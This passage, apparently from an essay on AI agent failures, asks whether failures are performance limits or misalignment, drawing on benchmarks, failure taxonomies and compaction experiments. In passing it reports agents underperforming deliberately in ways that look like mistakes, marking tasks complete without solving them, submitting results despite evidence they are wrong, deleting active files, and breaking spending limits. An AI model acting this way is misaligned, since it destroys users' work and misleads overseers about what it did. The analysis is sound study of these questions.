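| Long contexts | Roughly, from the number of similar passages | Often | The loss is, but its consequences may not be |
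| Distraction | Poorly | Yes, but the experimenter may be doing part of the task | Not always |
| Random sampling | Yes, from the token probabilities | Yes, if the right answer is the most common one | The draw is, but the probabilities may not be |

The last column is mostly inference, because few experimenters have varied who stands to gain from a mistake. An easy test would be to have an agent add up the same 200-line invoice, working for the buyer in half of the runs and for the seller in the other half. If its mistakes are slips, they should go in the same directions whichever side it works for. If the total tends to come out low for the buyer and high for the seller, something other than a performance limit is affecting it.

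### A boundary that moves

A list of models' limits goes out of date quickly. Models now find passages in a million tokens of text that models from a year earlier missed, and the length of the tasks they can do without writing out any reasoning has been doubling about once a year.

The boundary also depends on what counts as the system. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an ability missing from a bare model may appear once a harness surrounds it. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, adding reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. They compare a harness's stored records to a notebook that someone consults reliably, which some philosophers regard as part of that person's mind. On this view, competence belongs to the model and the harness together. If the harness then drops a user's rule from its summary, the system has lost the rule in normal operation,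 and it is doubtful that the system was ever competent to follow rules over a long job. Someone studying the bare model would call the same failure a slip, because the model would have followed the rule if it had received it.

I think a defender can accept all of this.

A performance limit can be real even if it changes, just as the weight a person can lift changes with training but still limits what they can carry on any given day. Anyone who claims that a failure was a slip therefore has to specify the model, the harness and the settings. The claim can be true of that combination even if the next version doesn't have the same problem.

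Some limits also do not shrink as models improve. *PHRBench* (2026) measured how well models reason with hallucinated material inserted into their context. Accuracy fell by 7.7% on average and by 16.9% for GPT-5.2, the largest drop. Among Qwen 2.5 models, the drop doubled to 8.0% as size increased from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Part of this trend may exist because models that get more answers right have more correct answers to lose, but greater ability clearly did not protect these models.

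### Limits of different kinds

The five limits also have different origins. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish a model's properties before training, such as its architecture, from those of the trained model. The bound on depth belongs to the untrained model, since it holds for any weights. Susceptibility to distraction belongs at least partly to the trained model, because reinforcement learning has reduced it without changing the architecture. Temperature belongs to neither, since an operator can change it between questions.

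Even a single limit can have more than one kind of cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* traces models' poor use of long contexts partly to the dilution of attention and partly to training texts that rarely fill the later positions of the context window. Longer training texts would help with the second problem but not the first.

The limits also differ in how they interfere with an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways competent people and animals can fail. A bilingual child may miss a word because the word from the other language interferes, which resembles distraction. A student may fail at a sum without pen and paper, which resembles limited computation per token. Other failures occur because the subject lacks something it relies on, such as the letters of a word when a model receives only tokens. Random sampling doesn't fit any of these descriptions well.

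One reply is that a category can be defined by what its members do, whatever they are made of. Fog, a dirty windscreen and the wrong glasses have little in common physically, but each can stop a driver from reading a road sign. Removing the obstacle shows that the driver is able to read. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the category with rather limited use. An investigator can use it to choose what kind of test to run, but not to infer anything about one limit from another.

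### Limits that other systems share

If failures come from how transformers work, other architectures should escape them. A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. Each update can build on the one before, so a suitable network could follow the swaps among Ann, Ben and the others in a single reading, however long the list. But the fixed memory creates a different problem. If it consists of *m* numbers with *b* bits each, and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, the number of random tokens that the network can store exactly is at most

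$$N = \frac{m\,b}{\log_2 V}$$

With 16,384 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, the network can retain at most about *N* = 15,000 random tokens. It could retain more ordinary text, which is more predictable, but would still lose information once the text was long enough. A standard transformer stores keys and values for every token, so its memory grows with the text.

State-space models also have a fixed-size memory, but they update it by a simpler rule that allows parallel training. Yuan and colleagues suggest them as one way around the transformer's limits. They look unlikely to overcome the limit on depth, because *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* showed that common designs face the same TC⁰ bound as transformers. Changing the architecture would also not fix problems caused by tokenization or sampling, which happen outside the network.

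Some limits apply to every computable model, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* proves one such limit by listing all possible models and all possible inputs, then defining the correct answer to each input as something other than the output of the model at the same place in the list. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. But these answers are defined specifically to make the models wrong, so the proof doesn't show that models must fail at questions people actually ask. Such an error also wouldn't be a slip, because even ideal conditions wouldn't remove it.

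Other failures affect only some transformers. Models that have learned a fact in the form "A is B" often can't use it as "B is A". Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report that this problem doesn't affect BERT, an older transformer that learns from the text on both sides of a missing word. Training in only one direction is therefore a more likely cause than the transformer design.

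People have similar limits. For example, old information can disrupt their memory of newer information, although Song and colleagues report that this happens much more in language models. The idea of a performance limit still applies, since linguists developed it to describe people. But the phrase "transformer limits" is a problem, because only two of the five limits, the dilution of attention and the fixed depth, follow from the transformer's design, and state-space models share the bound on depth.

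### Remedies that a model doesn't use

A model that answers immediately, without tools, may have no way around its limits. An agent can usually write out its steps, run a program or reread its instructions. If it could have done so but didn't, the failure looks more like bad judgment, which training shapes, than an inability to get around the limit.

A simple calculation separates the possible reasons. Suppose that an answer is wrong with probability *q*, that an error costs the user *L*, and that a check costs *c* and would catch the error. The check is worth making if

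$$qL > c$$

Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, an error would do 100 units of harm, and the effort of checking counts as 1 unit. The agent should check. It may fail to because it puts the chance of error at only 0.5%, which is a gap in its self-knowledge. Or training may have penalised long answers so heavily that the agent acts as if the effort counted as 5 units. It is then putting shorter answers ahead of the user's interests, which is a mild form of having the wrong goal.

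*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, shows how hard such cases are to classify. A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs into tool-use, alignment and logic problems. An agent that never makes the critical tool call has a tool-use problem, while one that submits a result despite explicit evidence that it is wrong has an alignment problem. Both agents skipped a step that would have helped, but they differ in what they had reason to know.

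That difference is also the best reply to the argument. A model can use a remedy only if it has some sign that it needs one, and a performance limit can remove that sign along with the information. For example, an agent whose summary has dropped a rule has no sign that there is anything to reread. Some failures also have no remedy for the model to neglect, such as the visual errors in Humanity's First Exam, which extra reasoning did little to correct.

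The argument succeeds, though, for agents with tools and clear warning signs. Defenders could try to extend the category to cover unused remedies, citing Millière and Rathkopf's example of an animal that recognises itself in a mirror but isn't motivated to remove a mark from its face. But if a lack of motivation counts as a performance limit, so might a habit that training rewarded, and the distinction between a slip and a wrong goal would disappear.

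### Causes that work together

A lost instruction does harm only if the agent's behaviour without it is harmful. In the compaction experiments, agents that lost a company's spending limit often broke it, but they rarely broke safety rules that matched their usual behaviour. The harm has two causes, and it may be impossible to say how much each contributed. Suppose that the harness loses a rule in half of all runs and that the agent does harm in 40% of the runs without it. If it never does harm when it has the rule, the overall rate is

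$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$$

Either better summaries or a more cautious agent could prevent all of the harm, so poor summaries and lack of caution don't have separate shares of it that add up to 100%. A model could also deliberately underperform in a way that looks like a mistake.

Mixed causes are common in other fields, and investigators can still test each cause. A car may leave the road because of both ice and worn tyres, and engineers can still measure how each affects its grip, but they can't assign every crash to one cause or the other. Performance limits can therefore still be causes of failure, but the argument counts against using them to divide failures into separate groups.

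### Where published taxonomies put the limits

Many recent taxonomies sort failures by where they appear, which spreads the five limits across different categories. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) divides 15 failure modes among the model's reasoning, its prompt and context, and the surrounding system. *UniACE* (2026) puts context overflow and timeouts under execution, and reasoning errors under decisions. It allows several labels for one failed run. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) puts both missed context and disobeyed instructions under reasoning, so it would group an agent that overlooked a rule with one that disregarded it.

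*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) sorts failures by type of risk. One example is an agent that misinterprets an instruction and deletes active files because their names match "old". The paper classifies this as an alignment failure, alongside agents that mark tasks complete without solving them. Someone investigating the deleted files would probably suspect ignorance before misalignment.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) criticises sorting failures by their symptoms. An agent stuck in an endless loop and one that gradually violates a safety rule might both get the label "planning failure", although they need different repairs.

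Song and colleagues come closer to defining a category of limits. They call failures "fundamental" if they are usually intrinsic to the architecture and affect many tasks, and they distinguish these from weaknesses in particular applications and from unstable performance when a question changes slightly. They classify counting errors as fundamental and attribute them to tokenization, positional encoding and the training data. They list errors caused by irrelevant text twice, once under cognitive biases, which they call fundamental, and once under robustness problems, citing the same 2023 study by Shi and colleagues both times. They also trace some "fundamental" failures partly to training data and human feedback, so the label covers more than limits of the architecture.

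Other researchers sort failures by what would help. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) examined 200 records of failed hacking attempts and separated failures that better tools and documentation can resolve (42%) from those that persist. Adding the missing documentation raised the completion rate on one set of tasks from 27% to 38%. Documentation supplies knowledge, so the failures it removed came mostly from ignorance, whereas a similar improvement in a constraint-removal test would point to a performance limit. The persistent failures include cases where agents lost track of their progress in long tasks, and some of those may have been slips.

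Shah and colleagues also group risks by the kind of remedy they need, and they say that their groups overlap. Misalignment means that the system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, and a mistake means that it didn't know it would cause harm. If the harness dropped a rule and harm followed, that would be a mistake. But their detailed definition of "knowing" covers any harmful output whose cause lies in the model or its training, even if the model can't put that cause into words and only a probe could detect it. Read literally, this would classify a harmful miscount as misalignment if a learned preference for even numbers caused it.

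The most useful scheme for this question records four things about each failure: who or what was responsible, the mechanism, the stage of the work and the ability involved. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) used it in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* to code 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. In their example, a tool call may fail because the agent invented a wrong argument, because the outside service was down, or because the service returned a garbled response that the agent didn't check. These failures have similar symptoms but need different repairs.

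Their results also show how difficult this is in practice. In a pilot, agreement between coders was only about 0.3 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they refined the rules, two people reached 0.71 when judging who or what was responsible for each failure in a sample of 150 from GitHub. Only 10 of the 1,196 GitHub failures were labeled "mixed". Mixed causes may be rare, but bug reports often stop at the first cause someone can fix, and nobody replayed these failures to look for a second one.

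### A kind of failure or a kind of cause

The best reason to treat performance limits as defining a kind of failure is practical. In the clearest cases, a single change restores success without teaching the model anything, and the errors don't favour anyone. Such failures don't require retraining, so someone who runs thousands of agents needs to know how many of the agents' failures are of this kind.

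The best reason to treat performance limits as a kind of cause, rather than a type of failure, is that the same limit can contribute to failures of every sort and even prevent some. A short context window can make a well-meaning agent forget a rule, and it may also have stopped Claude Opus 4.8 from finishing some attacks in UK AISI's exercises.

The evidence on mixed causes and unused remedies favours the second view. Some failures can still be classed as slips, namely those that lifting a limit would have prevented by itself, but there will be no sharp line between slips and other kinds of failure. An investigator who finds the "survey-data" folder deleted should therefore record separately whether the summary dropped the instruction, whether the agent understood the command, and what its training rewarded, because more than one of these may have contributed to the deletion.
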